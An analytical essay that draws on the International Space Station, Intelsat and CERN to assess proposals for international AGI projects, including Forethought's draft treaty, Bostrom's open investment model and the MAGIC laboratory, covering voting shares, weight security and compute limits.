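The station was over budget long before Russia joined. In 1984, NASA first estimated that it would cost about $8 billion and have people living aboard permanently by 1994. By 1993, NASA expected the design of the time, called Freedom, to cost $31.3 billion through 2000. GAO audits federal programmes for Congress, and its *Space Station* (1993) put the cost at $43 billion, plus at least $78 billion more through 2027. Much of the gap came from costs that NASA had left out, including support for the station over its planned 30-year life.

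Russia's entry was partly an attempt to save a troubled programme, but it put a Russian part, the Zvezda service module, on the critical path, so a delay to Zvezda would hold up all the later steps. No crew could live on the station until Zvezda arrived, because it would provide the first living quarters and life support. It would also steer the station and raise its orbit.

The Russian government failed to provide enough money. GAO (1997) told Congress to expect an eight-month delay, and GAO's *Space Station* (1997) reported that the delay had already cost NASA at least several hundred million dollars. The 1998 agreement gave the other partners little to enforce because it made each partner's obligations subject to its national budget and required only best efforts to get the money.

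The first module, Zarya, which Russia had built with American money, went up in November 1998, and the American module Unity followed in December. The journalist Anatoly Zak, in *A timeline of ISS missions*, dates the launch of the next module, Zvezda, to 12 July 2000, 19 months after Unity's. The first resident crew left for the station on 31 October, in a Russian Soyuz.

NASA had prepared for Russian failures while it waited. According to GAO's testimony in April 1999, NASA was having a temporary control module built in the United States, modifying Zarya, and planning a permanent American system for raising the station's orbit. It also intended to pay the Russian agency to finish Zvezda and build more spacecraft. Members at a U.S. House hearing discussed NASA's wish to help fund Russia's mission control, because the station would need it in its first months. GAO reported that August that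 the expected cost of guarding against Russian failures had reached $1.2 billion. Zvezda made the temporary module unnecessary, and NASA never launched it.

The United States therefore paid its partner to deliver and also funded a substitute in case it didn't. This was expensive, but it kept the programme going. NASA could do it because it had the money and could at least design a replacement.

Russia was also far from the only cause of trouble. The overrun on NASA's main contract with Boeing more than tripled between April 1996 and 1997, to $291 million. Nobody can say how a purely American station would have turned out, but Freedom's record gives little reason to think it would have been cheap. NASA still spends about $4.1 billion a year, or 16% of its budget, on running the ISS, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations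 through 2030* (2024).

### Cooperation after Crimea and the invasion of 2022

NASA's dependence on Russia grew when it retired the Shuttle in July 2011. Soyuz was then the only way for a crew to get to the station and back until SpaceX first flew astronauts there in May 2020. NASA bought seats from Russia, and with only one seller the price rose steeply.

After Russia seized Crimea, NASA suspended most of its contacts with the Russian government in April 2014 but made an exception for the station. The partners also kept operating it after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. That July, NASA and Roscosmos agreed to carry each other's astronauts without payment, so that if one side had to ground its spacecraft, the other's would still bring up someone trained to look after each half of the station.

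The arrangement has lasted. In July 2026 the American astronaut Anil Menon flew to the station on a Soyuz with two Russians, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). HuffPost Greece reported that three Americans, three Russians and a Canadian were living aboard in early December.

Engineering probably explains much of this. The Russian half has the main engines and the American half generates much of the electricity that the Russian half uses, so neither side could simply detach its modules and continue. Prestige and jobs must have helped too. But dependence alone doesn't guarantee cooperation. In 2022 ESA ended its work with Russia on a Mars rover even though the mission relied on a Russian rocket and lander. ESA could take years to replace the Russian parts because the rover was still on the ground, whereas the station had people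 aboard who needed both halves to work every day.

Mutual dependence did not settle technical disputes either. Small cracks in Zvezda have leaked air for years, and NASA's inspector general called them a top safety risk in 2024. NASA and Roscosmos had not then agreed on how large a leak would be too large, TIME reported. They have also argued about the cause and the repair. On 5 June 2026, while Russia was trying to seal a crack, NASA ordered five astronauts into their SpaceX capsule for about two hours in case they had to leave. South China Morning Post's *Astronauts take shelter as air leaks worsen on International Space Station* (2026) put the leak at about 900 grams of air a day, double the recent rate. Roscosmos said the crew was in no immediate danger. NASA could protect its own crew, but Russia owns the module and repairs it.

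Russia will have influence until the end of the programme. In 2024 it was the only partner that had not committed to operating the station through 2030. NASA had hired SpaceX to build a vehicle to bring the station down safely, but the plan also needed Russian engines. In July 2026 the head of Roscosmos announced an extension through 2030, and the office of a Russian deputy prime minister described a joint plan to end flights late that year.

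### China's separate station

The partnership never included China. Since 2011 American law has barred NASA from spending money on direct cooperation with China without specific permission. The station agreement is another obstacle, because an outside country can use a module only if all the partners agree.

China built its own station, Tiangong, launching the first module in April 2021 and completing the basic three-module structure in late 2022. The American ban doesn't fully explain the programme, since China had been planning a station since 1992. But by the time the first module launched, the United States had blocked the main alternative, which was joining the ISS. A country that can build every essential part itself also has less need of partners.

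China's separate space station did not weaken the ISS. Leaving China out of an AI consortium would be riskier, especially if the members wanted to slow down for safety. Chinese labs are close behind and would have no obligation to slow down with them.

### Modules and model weights

If Japan left the ISS, it would still own the Kibo laboratory, but Kibo has no power supply of its own and is attached to other partners' modules. The remaining partners would lose Japan's supplies and expertise. Both sides would be worse off, so they have a reason to settle their disputes.

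If a country left an AI consortium after copying the finished model, each side could run the model without the other, so legal ownership of a share would matter little. To prevent this, Brundage, whose plan for a shared AI project allows for sites in several places, says nobody should be able to remove the weights without a highly visible series of decisions involving many people.

One possible safeguard is to put the data centres in several countries. That does little if every site holds a complete copy of the model, because any host government could seize the copy on its territory. It works better if each site holds only part of the model, or only part of the computing power needed to train the next one. A country that seized its local site would then get something closer to a single module of the space station. But distant sites would have to exchange huge amounts of data. A model also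 takes far fewer chips to run than to train, so limiting each country's computing power would not stop it from using a full copy if it got one.

Partners could also encrypt the weights and split the key so that several of them must cooperate to unlock the model. Forethought's two-thirds rule for its founding countries is one version of this. If every partner must agree, any one of them can halt the work, as Russia did for a time with Zvezda, but if a bare majority is enough, that majority can shut out the rest.

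Encrypting a stored model is also easier than encrypting one in use. The chips normally have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the chips may find a way to copy the weights. Some chips have protected areas meant to prevent this, but when Brundage wrote his proposal, those areas were too small for a full-size commercial model. A split key would therefore depend on better hardware and on inspectors all the partners trusted.

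Brundage also suggests trying a division of knowledge, in which different people learn different parts of the training method. The station's limits on manufacturing data have a similar effect, since a partner that leaves doesn't know how to rebuild everyone else's modules. He worries that dividing knowledge too much would make it impossible for outsiders to trust the AI project. Dividing knowledge also wouldn't stop someone from running a finished model they had already copied.

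Even without these safeguards, a country that left with a copy of the model would lose access to later models and to the shared chips and staff. This could keep members in a consortium while models were improving quickly, because an old copy would soon be outdated. Members would have less reason to stay if the copied model were good enough at AI research to help a departing country build the next one itself.

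## Intelsat and the proposal for an Intelsat for AGI

Intelsat's members needed one another because a satellite link between two countries is useless unless both have a ground station. This dependence was simpler than that of the space station's partners, but the terms were less equal, since the United States held a majority of the votes and an American company ran the satellites for the first fifteen years. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, thinks this mixture of American control and allied influence could also work for AGI. He and Rose Hadshar wrote Forethought's 2025 history of Intelsat, and in January 2026 he followed it with a draft treaty.

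### A private company with a public mandate

In 1960 AT&T, the telephone company that carried almost all international calls from the United States, told regulators it planned to build a satellite network. It was working on satellites at medium altitude, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations to track them. Most calls were between the United States and Europe, so AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries.

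President Kennedy's government wanted a network that reached those countries, both as a quick success in the space race and as a source of influence against the Soviet Union. That favoured geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth and work with simpler ground stations. Three of them can cover almost all of the Earth outside the polar regions (*Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, a 1965 legal note).

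The State and Justice Departments wanted the government to own the system. The Pentagon preferred private ownership because it feared that new legislation would take too long. Congress compromised in August 1962 by creating the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT. The company described itself (COMSAT 1978) as privately owned but legally required to build a global system with other countries. Telephone companies held half the shares and the public held the other half, and the president appointed three of the fifteen directors.

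European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but found they lacked the technology, so they negotiated as a bloc instead. The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight, and kept the talks out of the United Nations, where it expected most countries to favour one vote per country. Eleven countries joined at the start, in August 1964.

### How the United States could be outvoted, and how it couldn't

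Each member had a percentage quota that set its votes and its share of the costs and satellites. The negotiators based the quotas on forecasts of international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, which raised the American share by including calls to places like Hawaii and Guam.

The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the original quotas. The United States had 61.0%, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, Canada 3.75%, Australia 2.75% and Japan 2.0%. Europe as a whole had 30.5%. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1%, which looks like an error.

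Members were supposed to seek unanimity. If they failed, a simple majority settled ordinary matters, so the United States could decide those alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed more, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite. Supporters had to have at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had by itself. With the original quotas, the rule worked like this:

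- A proposal needed 61 + 12.5 = 73.5 votes. The other members had only 39 between them, so they could pass nothing without the United States.
- Canada, Japan and Australia could give the United States 3.75 + 2.0 + 2.75 = 8.5 votes. It still needed four more, which had to come from Europe.
- If 60 days passed without agreement, the required margin fell to 8.5 for some decisions about building the first global system. The three non-European allies had exactly that many.

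So Europe could delay those decisions by two months but could not block the United States if the other allies agreed. No single ally could impose or veto anything, although the United States needed the support of Canada, Japan and Australia if all of Europe was opposed.

New members could take up to 17% of the votes, and everyone else's quota would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore fall from 61% to 50.6% (61 × 0.83). Had it started at 60.1%, it could have fallen just below half, so only the higher figure fits the guaranteed majority Forethought describes. New members also weakened Europe's position. Once they held about 4.4% of the votes, they and the three non-European allies of the United States could together supply the 12.5-vote margin if they all sided with it.

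In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. The formal rules may still have mattered, because everyone knew who would win a vote.

### Open contracts and closed rockets

COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. The 1964 agreement required COMSAT to seek the best equipment at the best price and, when bids were about equally good, to spread the work among members roughly according to their quotas. European firms therefore had no guaranteed share, which made Intelsat less useful to them as industrial policy than the space station later was.

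In an online discussion of its report, Forethought described Intelsat as sharing all its technical information, but the treaty's sharing terms did not cover anything to do with rockets, which could carry nuclear warheads as well as satellites. Members could use other inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, as long as they used them for the system.

Rockets also let the United States protect Intelsat from competition. A 1965 presidential directive barred the launch of rival communications satellites in the United States, and Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979. The directive worked because others could not build their own rockets, much as a ban on selling advanced chips might work for AI if others could not make the chips.

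### Renegotiation and decline

Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. The treaty's target for basic global coverage had been late 1967. The Soviet Union's rival system, Intersputnik, followed in 1971 and stayed small.

The 1964 terms were temporary. To get an agreement quickly, the United States had promised to negotiate a permanent one later. It expected its technological lead to shrink anyway, and it cared most about the early decisions, such as which satellites to use. Talks on the permanent agreement began in February 1969, and Japan and Australia proposed the compromise that became the basis for a deal. The permanent terms took effect in February 1973, three years later than planned.

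The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system, and ended COMSAT's role as manager by 1979. It also created an assembly where every country had one vote and important questions needed a two-thirds majority. The assembly could only make recommendations about separate satellite systems, not forbid them.

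Domestic satellites began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. In 1983 American companies asked permission to compete as well. Cowhey and Aronson's *The Great Satellite Shootout* describes the first challenger, Orion, as a small company with "no satellites and no known customers". President Reagan allowed competition the following year. Fibre-optic cables later took over much of the telephone traffic, and in 2001 the members privatised Intelsat. A small intergovernmental body, ITSO, still checks that the private company meets its public-service obligations.

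Intelsat did what its founders wanted and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. But the United States, its largest member, protected that monopoly and then helped to end it. A country that joins a similar AI project would have to consider what happens when US interests change.

### MacAskill's draft treaty

Forethought's 2026 design has nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to producing advanced chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, despite its importance as a chipmaker, because he hopes China might join later. Taiwan, China and other countries could become non-founding members, as could companies worth more than $1 trillion.

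The ownership would be divided as follows:

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half divided equally and half by population |
| For sale in stages to other members, including companies | 23% |

Founders would invest in proportion to their shares, and only countries would have votes. The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. Under some other proposals, an international laboratory would replace private developers.

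Members would agree not to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved. They would also have to let the project check that the model couldn't do much to automate AI research. A country outside the project would be in good standing if it kept to the same training limit and didn't attack members. Countries in good standing could buy access to some models, trade in AI products, and get part of the profits, and members would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

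The training limit already looks too high. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a tenth of the limit. The ban as drafted would therefore have allowed some of the frontier work it is meant to stop. MacAskill would let the project change the limit as algorithms improve, but the project would need to learn of the improvements quickly, and labs often keep them secret.

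The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. In return, he wants a lead big enough for the project to slow down or stop when AI starts to improve itself. The argument depends on the project using its lead that way, but the United States would have enough votes to block a pause.

### Who could stop the United States

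Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority of votes, so the United States could usually make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds. These include which company to hire, what values to train into the AI, when to release a model, and whether to change the treaty.

The two-thirds threshold appears to require near-unanimity among the founders. The United States has 52% of the votes and the other eight founders have 15%, for a total of 67%, just above the 66.7% needed. If the eight shared their 15% equally, each would have about 1.9%, and any one of them could block a decision that only founders supported.

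That calculation assumes that somebody votes the remaining 33%. The shares for sale would have no votes while they were unsold or if companies bought them. The design is also unclear about whether countries outside the project could vote the 10% set aside for countries in good standing. The threshold changes a great deal with the answer:

| Who votes the remaining 33% | Total votes | Two thirds | Extra votes the US needs |
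|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 67 | 44.7 | None |
| Only countries in good standing, with 10% | 77 | 51.3 | None |
| Only countries that buy the 23% for sale | 90 | 60.0 | 8.0 |
| Both groups | 100 | 66.7 | 14.7 |

If the vote counted only shares with voting rights, the United States could make major decisions alone at the start, when the project would choose its developer and write the rules for its first models. Intelsat avoided this problem by requiring a fixed number of votes in addition to the largest member's.

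The main text of MacAskill's proposal has a second safeguard, which would also require at least two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. The United States would then need the support of five of the other eight, whatever happened to the unsold shares. This rule does much more to limit American power than the weighted vote, but the draft treaty in the appendix leaves it out.

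The physical safeguards also give each founder equal weight. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and every founder's leader would have access to switches that could shut them down. The founders would each hold part of the encrypted model weights. MacAskill suggests a method such as Shamir's Secret Sharing, which splits a key so that a chosen number of holders can rebuild it, while any smaller number learn nothing about it. With a threshold of six, any four founders could keep the weights locked. Six of America's partners could also unlock them without its consent, which the US government would probably find hard to accept.

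In the notes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill acknowledges that the United States might reject the shut-off switches as well. He offers a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. This would reduce the damage a single nervous government could do, but would leave the United States free to carry on with its own chips.

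### Why countries might join

MacAskill expects the United States to gain money, foreign researchers and a more secure supply of chips. American researchers who would refuse to work for a national project might also join an international one and accept its strict security. He expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If all members paid in proportion to their shares, a run three times as large would cost the United States about $1.6 trillion and the eight other founders a combined $450 billion. Sharing the cost would save the United States money but wouldn't dramatically change the budget.

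America's allies could also apply pressure. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips, or to sell them to China. Allies could close their markets to American AI, ban their citizens from working on it, or threaten to build a rival together, as European countries did when they set up Airbus to compete with Boeing. MacAskill wants them to form a coalition before they approach Washington, much as European countries did over Intelsat.

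The allies' alternative might be an American project in which they had no say, and even a small share would be better than that. Forethought adds that a small fraction of an enormous gain could satisfy everyone, which should make a deal easier to reach.

MacAskill concedes that many of the threats seem unlikely today. He expects governments to behave differently if they come to believe in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself and leaves other countries powerless. But he thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as something like electricity, important but manageable. In that case, they would care more about sharing costs and would give up less control.

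He also suggests that the threats needn't be very credible, because the treaty would require little of the United States. That is true of the draft treaty, under which Washington could control nearly everything, but much less true of the version with a founders' vote, shut-off switches and divided weights. Because that version would restrain the United States more, its allies would need to apply more pressure.

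MacAskill describes the proposal as tentative, and Forethought doesn't currently plan to pursue this line of work. He worries about slow decisions, an untested form of government and too much power in one place. He has become more hesitant since writing the note, and now thinks it more likely that a purely software-driven intelligence explosion would be modest and that companies would make AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons. Either would weaken the case for replacing competing labs with a shared project.

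### What satellites leave out

The civilian and military uses of AGI would be much harder to separate than those of communications satellites. Satellites could carry propaganda or military messages, but they couldn't be used to conquer anyone, and armed forces could run classified satellites separately from Intelsat. With AGI, the same model might be used to plan a factory and a cyberattack. Forethought regards this as a serious difficulty and suggests keeping the number of members with full technical access small.

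The founders would also have much less leverage over the United States than Intelsat's members did. Under the 1964 agreement, a country could leave with three months' notice if it paid what it owed. The United States still had good reason to stay because it needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory, but it would not need those stations to run an AGI.

The United States would need chips from abroad, at least for a while. It depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands today more than it depended on any ally for satellite technology. But Forethought accepts that its allies could lose this leverage once the United States had enough chips to develop AGI. If the project were three times as large as any private effort, half its data centres would be one and a half times as large as the biggest of those efforts. A government that seized the American half would therefore have plenty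 of computing power, unless the shut-off switches worked. It would also need the model's weights, and dividing the key protects them less while the chips are running the model.

The promise to renegotiate is another weak point. MacAskill's treaty would last until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever came first, and permanent arrangements would follow. Intelsat's renegotiation reduced American power when Europe's technology was widely expected to catch up. After AGI, the country in control might be further ahead than ever and have little reason to accept a smaller vote. The other founders would have more bargaining power before the project succeeded, so they would do better to settle the permanent terms then.

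In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill argues that the first AGI project might become so powerful that it was in effect a world government. His reason for waiting is that nobody knows how to design one well, and AI might help people do it better later. He would also keep the countries' voting weights fixed, so that nobody could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. But if the project might become that powerful, temporary rules could easily become permanent, and a 52% share would be a dangerous starting point.

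### Bostrom's alternative: sell shares

Bostrom wants to spread ownership without a new international body. In his 2025 proposal, "Open Global Investment", people and governments around the world would buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. Each company would stay under the laws of its home country, whose government could still block a dangerous product or insist on better security. He thinks the present situation is fairly close to this, since anyone with access to a stock market can buy shares in Alphabet or Meta.

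A company could follow Bostrom's open-investment model for sharing profits and still leave control with a few people. In his example, a company issues three classes of share, with one, ten and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the first, while the second and third might go only to people in countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI. The third could go to the founders and other important parties. Someone who held 1% of all the shares, all in the highest class, would have about 91% of the votes if everyone else held the lowest class. Bostrom says the numbers are only an example and that votes should ideally be spread widely too.

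Bostrom argues that even unequal share ownership would spread influence further than nationalisation. A US government project would exclude the 95.8% of the world's population who aren't American. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, and estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans. These figures are better evidence about profits than about power, because they ignore the difference between share classes. They also don't show that his model would be fairer than a project owned by several governments.

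Foreign investors would have to trust that the United States wouldn't seize the company once it became valuable. Bostrom would ask American leaders for public pledges and, if possible, laws and treaties against nationalisation. The company could also keep some of its data centres and model weights abroad. It could even give several countries keys to its American data centres. The centres would stop working unless enough of those countries regularly sent a signal, so no one country would have a veto.

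Such promises look less dependable since 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and threatened to make it change its terms for supplying the military. Shares in the company would have given a foreign government a financial stake in those disputes but little influence over them. Bostrom expects that the United States might restrict sales of its best AI, and that China and others would therefore keep their own projects. He hopes part-ownership would make them somewhat less anxious to race.

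The advantage of his model is that it could start at once. Private investors would pay for it, existing company law would apply, and the labs would have less reason to resist it than a government takeover. A treaty could come later. MacAskill's project needs governments to agree on membership, money and votes first. Reaching that agreement took two years for Intelsat, even though the United States had far more technology than its partners.

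MacAskill's strongest objection is that company boards are not designed to control political power. The head of a company with superintelligent AI might deceive the board or ignore it. Bostrom would rely on a double veto, in which neither the company nor the government could act without the other. This protects people only while the two are independent, but for a fast-moving technology Bostrom recommends very close ties between them, perhaps with officials inside the company. If the company and its government began to act as one, other countries' votes would be most valuable, but foreign shareholders would find it hardest to enforce their rights.

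Neither model would stop rivals by itself. Bostrom concedes that a joint project between governments might do more than shares in an American company to persuade China to close its own programme, but he considers both prospects remote.

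## One exclusive international laboratory: MAGIC and CERN for AI

MacAskill's design for Forethought would give the US a majority of shares, hire existing companies and put data centres in several countries. Other international proposals are far more centralised. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that many countries sponsor one laboratory and outlaw advanced AI development everywhere else. Although it is called a consortium, MAGIC would be a single project whose members would share the oversight and benefits but not each build a part.

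The phrase "CERN for AI" is used for different proposals. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, uses it for MAGIC, an exclusive international laboratory. Brundage uses it for a coalition of companies and countries that would grow step by step. *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, describes a European laboratory that would work alongside other developers.

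| Design | Sponsors | Where the work happens | Frontier work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Open to all countries, perhaps led at first by the US and China | One secure site, or a network of fewer than ten laboratories | Illegal |
| Brundage | A few countries and companies, including American ones, then more | One or several sites | Legal at first, perhaps not later |
| CFG | EU countries and close partners | A central site and partner institutions | Legal |

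### How MAGIC would work

Hausenloy and colleagues think audits of finished models come too late, because a system could become dangerous while it is still in training. They point out that governments don't wait until someone has made a biological weapon to impose controls. They therefore want constant oversight of training, with the power to abort it, and they think this requires a monopoly.

MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as the best of 2023, such as GPT-4. Its researchers would try to understand how these models work and prove that they stay within limits. They would build something slightly more capable only after doing both, and without a proof they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

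That wait could be long, because Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little evidence for safer designs and that the ones they know of can't compete with ordinary models that get more compute. If no proof came, the exclusive mandate would amount to a plain ban. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, asks for a ban directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives a similar reason for stopping: current training methods don't produce AI agents that people could trust with so much power.

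The laboratory would have no connection to the internet. Scientists would know only their own part of the work, accept monitoring of their private lives and face prison for leaks. They could not take a similar job after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. They cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that a large project can keep a secret, but it is a poor example because it had Soviet spies.

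The first benefits for members would probably be scientific results like those of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Every member could have such results, because they cost almost nothing to copy. Profits from more general AI might follow. But most members would never see the advanced research, because each extra participant adds a security risk, so they would have to trust the laboratory's account of what it had discovered. Hausenloy and colleagues expect countries to join anyway for the economic benefits and the greater safety.

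### Enforcing the ban

MAGIC's ban would cover any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Each member country would order the cloud companies on its territory to block larger runs, and members would check one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues think enforcement within a country would need no new monitoring, because cloud companies already track their customers' training runs.

This would miss any lab that owns its data centres. It would also leave Google to police itself, since it sells cloud computing and trains frontier models. A customer could also start training a model with one cloud company, save the weights and continue with another. The rule would have to count all the computation used to train a model, so the companies would need to share their records.

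To find training runs outside the cloud companies, members would need to know where the chips are, so Hausenloy and colleagues propose a "chip directory." Members would also refuse to sell AI chips, their designs or the equipment for making them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. But when they wrote in 2023, most buyers could get advanced chips without anyone tracking them, so the directory would start out missing many chips. Brundage suggests building location trackers and tamper-proof identity numbers into new chips, but in late 2024 he knew of no government or major company that treated these as a priority.

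The low threshold makes the search much harder. By Berg and Ho's estimate, GPT-4's training run was already 21 times MAGIC's limit. Their assumptions about chips show how little hardware a forbidden run would need:

1. The chips run for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed, and a less precise number format doubles the output.
2. To complete 10²⁴ operations in that time, they need a combined maximum speed of about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.
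3. At 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar, that costs about $6.6 million. It is equivalent to roughly 145 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Hausenloy and colleagues quote an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips for a state-of-the-art model, though far more could gather 145 chips.

Better algorithms would make this worse. Hausenloy and colleagues propose lowering the threshold as developers learn to do more with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two thirds each year, the threshold would have to drop 27-fold in three years. Inspectors would then be looking for five H100s, which fit in a single server.

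A limit of 10²⁶ would be far easier to enforce, because a run of that size takes about 14,500 H100s. But according to Kaplan, most of 2026's Claude models fell below it, so the limit would miss much of today's frontier. There may no longer be a threshold that is high enough to enforce but still low enough to restrict frontier development.

A limit on training also would not stop developers from improving a capable model whose weights are already public, either through post-training or by letting it compute for longer before it answers.

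Belfield (2025) proposes separating enforcement from development in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An international agency would monitor countries' rules for frontier AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would limit the spread of advanced chips, starting from existing export controls. This system would face many of the same technical problems as an exclusive international laboratory, but it wouldn't depend on every country accepting one.

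### When a state cheats

A government could hide a project more easily than a company could, since it controls its own inspectors. MAGIC's caution would also increase the reward for cheating, because while its scientists waited for a proof, a secret laboratory would need only modest progress to have the most capable AI in the world.

Miotti would use export controls and sanctions to pressure countries outside the treaty, and offer technical expertise to those that joined. He relies on "typical diplomatic measures" to stop outsiders from building AI smarter than humans. That is vague for what he considers an extinction risk, and sanctions have not always stopped countries from building nuclear weapons.

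He wrote the plan for Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Under it, one major country would limit training runs at home and then draft a treaty, which most of the leading AI powers would sign within a year of the summit. No major country set such a limit, and no treaty followed.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose that the United States and China jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. This would bring in the two governments most able to break a ban. Each would also see up close what the other's scientists could do, though either could still take what it learned to a secret project at home.

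The obvious precedent is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 United States proposal for international control of nuclear energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. Brundage accepts that a joint AI project could fail in the same way, but he sees two differences. Companies were the first to develop AI, whereas nuclear weapons began as military projects. Chipmaking also depends on machines that only ASML can supply, while he thinks a country can find more than one supplier for each part of a nuclear weapon. This dependence on ASML gives a coalition leverage, but perhaps only for a while, because Brundage expects China to become more competitive in chips within several years.

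Hausenloy and colleagues prefer the Montreal Protocol as a precedent. Under that treaty, countries phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Industry had safer substitutes for those chemicals, but under MAGIC, countries would give up the most capable AI before anyone had a safe replacement.

### Who would check the monopoly

If MAGIC's scientists said that a model was safe, no other laboratory could test the claim on comparable models of its own. Miotti's version gives MAGIC even more power. MAGIC would set the limit above which nobody else may train, and a lower limit above which companies must prove their models safe. It would also certify the national regulators who judge the proofs.

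MAGIC would also run an emergency "kill switch" for halting training or withdrawing a model already in use. Officials would practise using it, and Miotti suggests starting at the national level with a drill in which the government and OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

The only organisation allowed to build frontier AI would thus also decide how close to the frontier anyone else could come. It could tighten the limits to protect its position, or judge its own models more leniently than a company's. Belfield's separate agency would remove that conflict of interest. But the agency would still need people who understood frontier models, and the monopoly would employ most of them.

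Sastry, Heim and colleagues are more hopeful about oversight by member states. They think an international project would have a stronger claim to legitimacy than a national or corporate one, especially if its members were accountable democracies from every region. They also suggest that the project could pause whenever a member had serious concerns about the next stage.

Brundage worries that a member country with a secret project could vote to slow down the shared one and use the time to catch up. He would give some decisions to randomly chosen people with no stake in a rival project, and require wider agreement for the most important decisions. He would keep the AI in one project but spread control over it widely, much as governments make an electricity monopoly serve everyone. He admits that a badly designed project would concentrate power more than the present system does. The randomly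 chosen people would depend on the laboratory's staff for their facts, so the protected channels for whistleblowers that he insists on are probably more important than the voting rules.

### A laboratory for dangerous things

*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), published by Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation, weighs the advantages of an international laboratory against those of a domestic "AGI Manhattan Project". The paper envisages a world where governments are ready for ambitious cooperation on AI safety and security. The laboratory would carry out a joint research mission, protect sensitive details of its work, and identify and respond to global security threats from advanced AI. The paper concludes with the idea's limitations and questions for further research.

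For rules and decision-making, they look to Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the deadliest viruses, such as Ebola. These laboratories are a better model than CERN for containing something dangerous. They are a weaker model for a monopoly, because there are dozens of them in many countries, and they can check one another's results. They also have no reason to send live viruses to customers, whereas an AI laboratory would have to release some version of its models for members to benefit from more than its research findings.

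A joint laboratory and a domestic Manhattan Project might look much the same from the inside, with vetted staff, a guarded site and strictly compartmentalized information. They differ in which governments can stop the work and which receive the results. China could find a joint laboratory without Chinese members just as threatening as an American project.

### What CERN shares, and what an AI version might share

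CERN is an intergovernmental laboratory near Geneva, whose member states pay for particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone. Particle physics was easy to share because its discoveries have no market. No company stood to lose business, and no government expected to profit by withholding the results.

The designers of a "CERN for AI" face choices that CERN never did, because AI has customers and companies already own most of the equipment. Brundage's list of choices includes the project's goal, its members and their reasons for joining. The designers must also decide whether the project will be a government agency, a non-profit or something else, whether it will start afresh or build on existing labs, whether it will replace other frontier development or complement it, and who will own and sell its products.

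Some versions would train no frontier models. Sastry and colleagues describe one that would only provide computing power for large research projects. The London think tank Chatham House suggests a CERN for AI could arrange access to companies' models so researchers could compare the models' safety, biases and reliability. Either would be a consortium, and governments could set it up without asking any lab to close.

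Brundage's own plan is much more ambitious. It has four overlapping steps:

1. Companies and governments develop chips and data centres that are secure against even the most capable thieves.
2. They pool safety research, search for flaws in one another's models and agree on how much risk to accept.
3. They combine compute, engineers and methods to take AI well beyond human intelligence.
4. They spread the benefits, for example through online access or weaker models that anyone can download.

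Security comes first because pooling methods too early would make a single theft far more valuable. MAGIC relies on a ban to give researchers time, while Brundage relies on a lead. With the best people and chips in one place, the project could be far enough ahead of smaller rivals to slow down when a safety test went badly.

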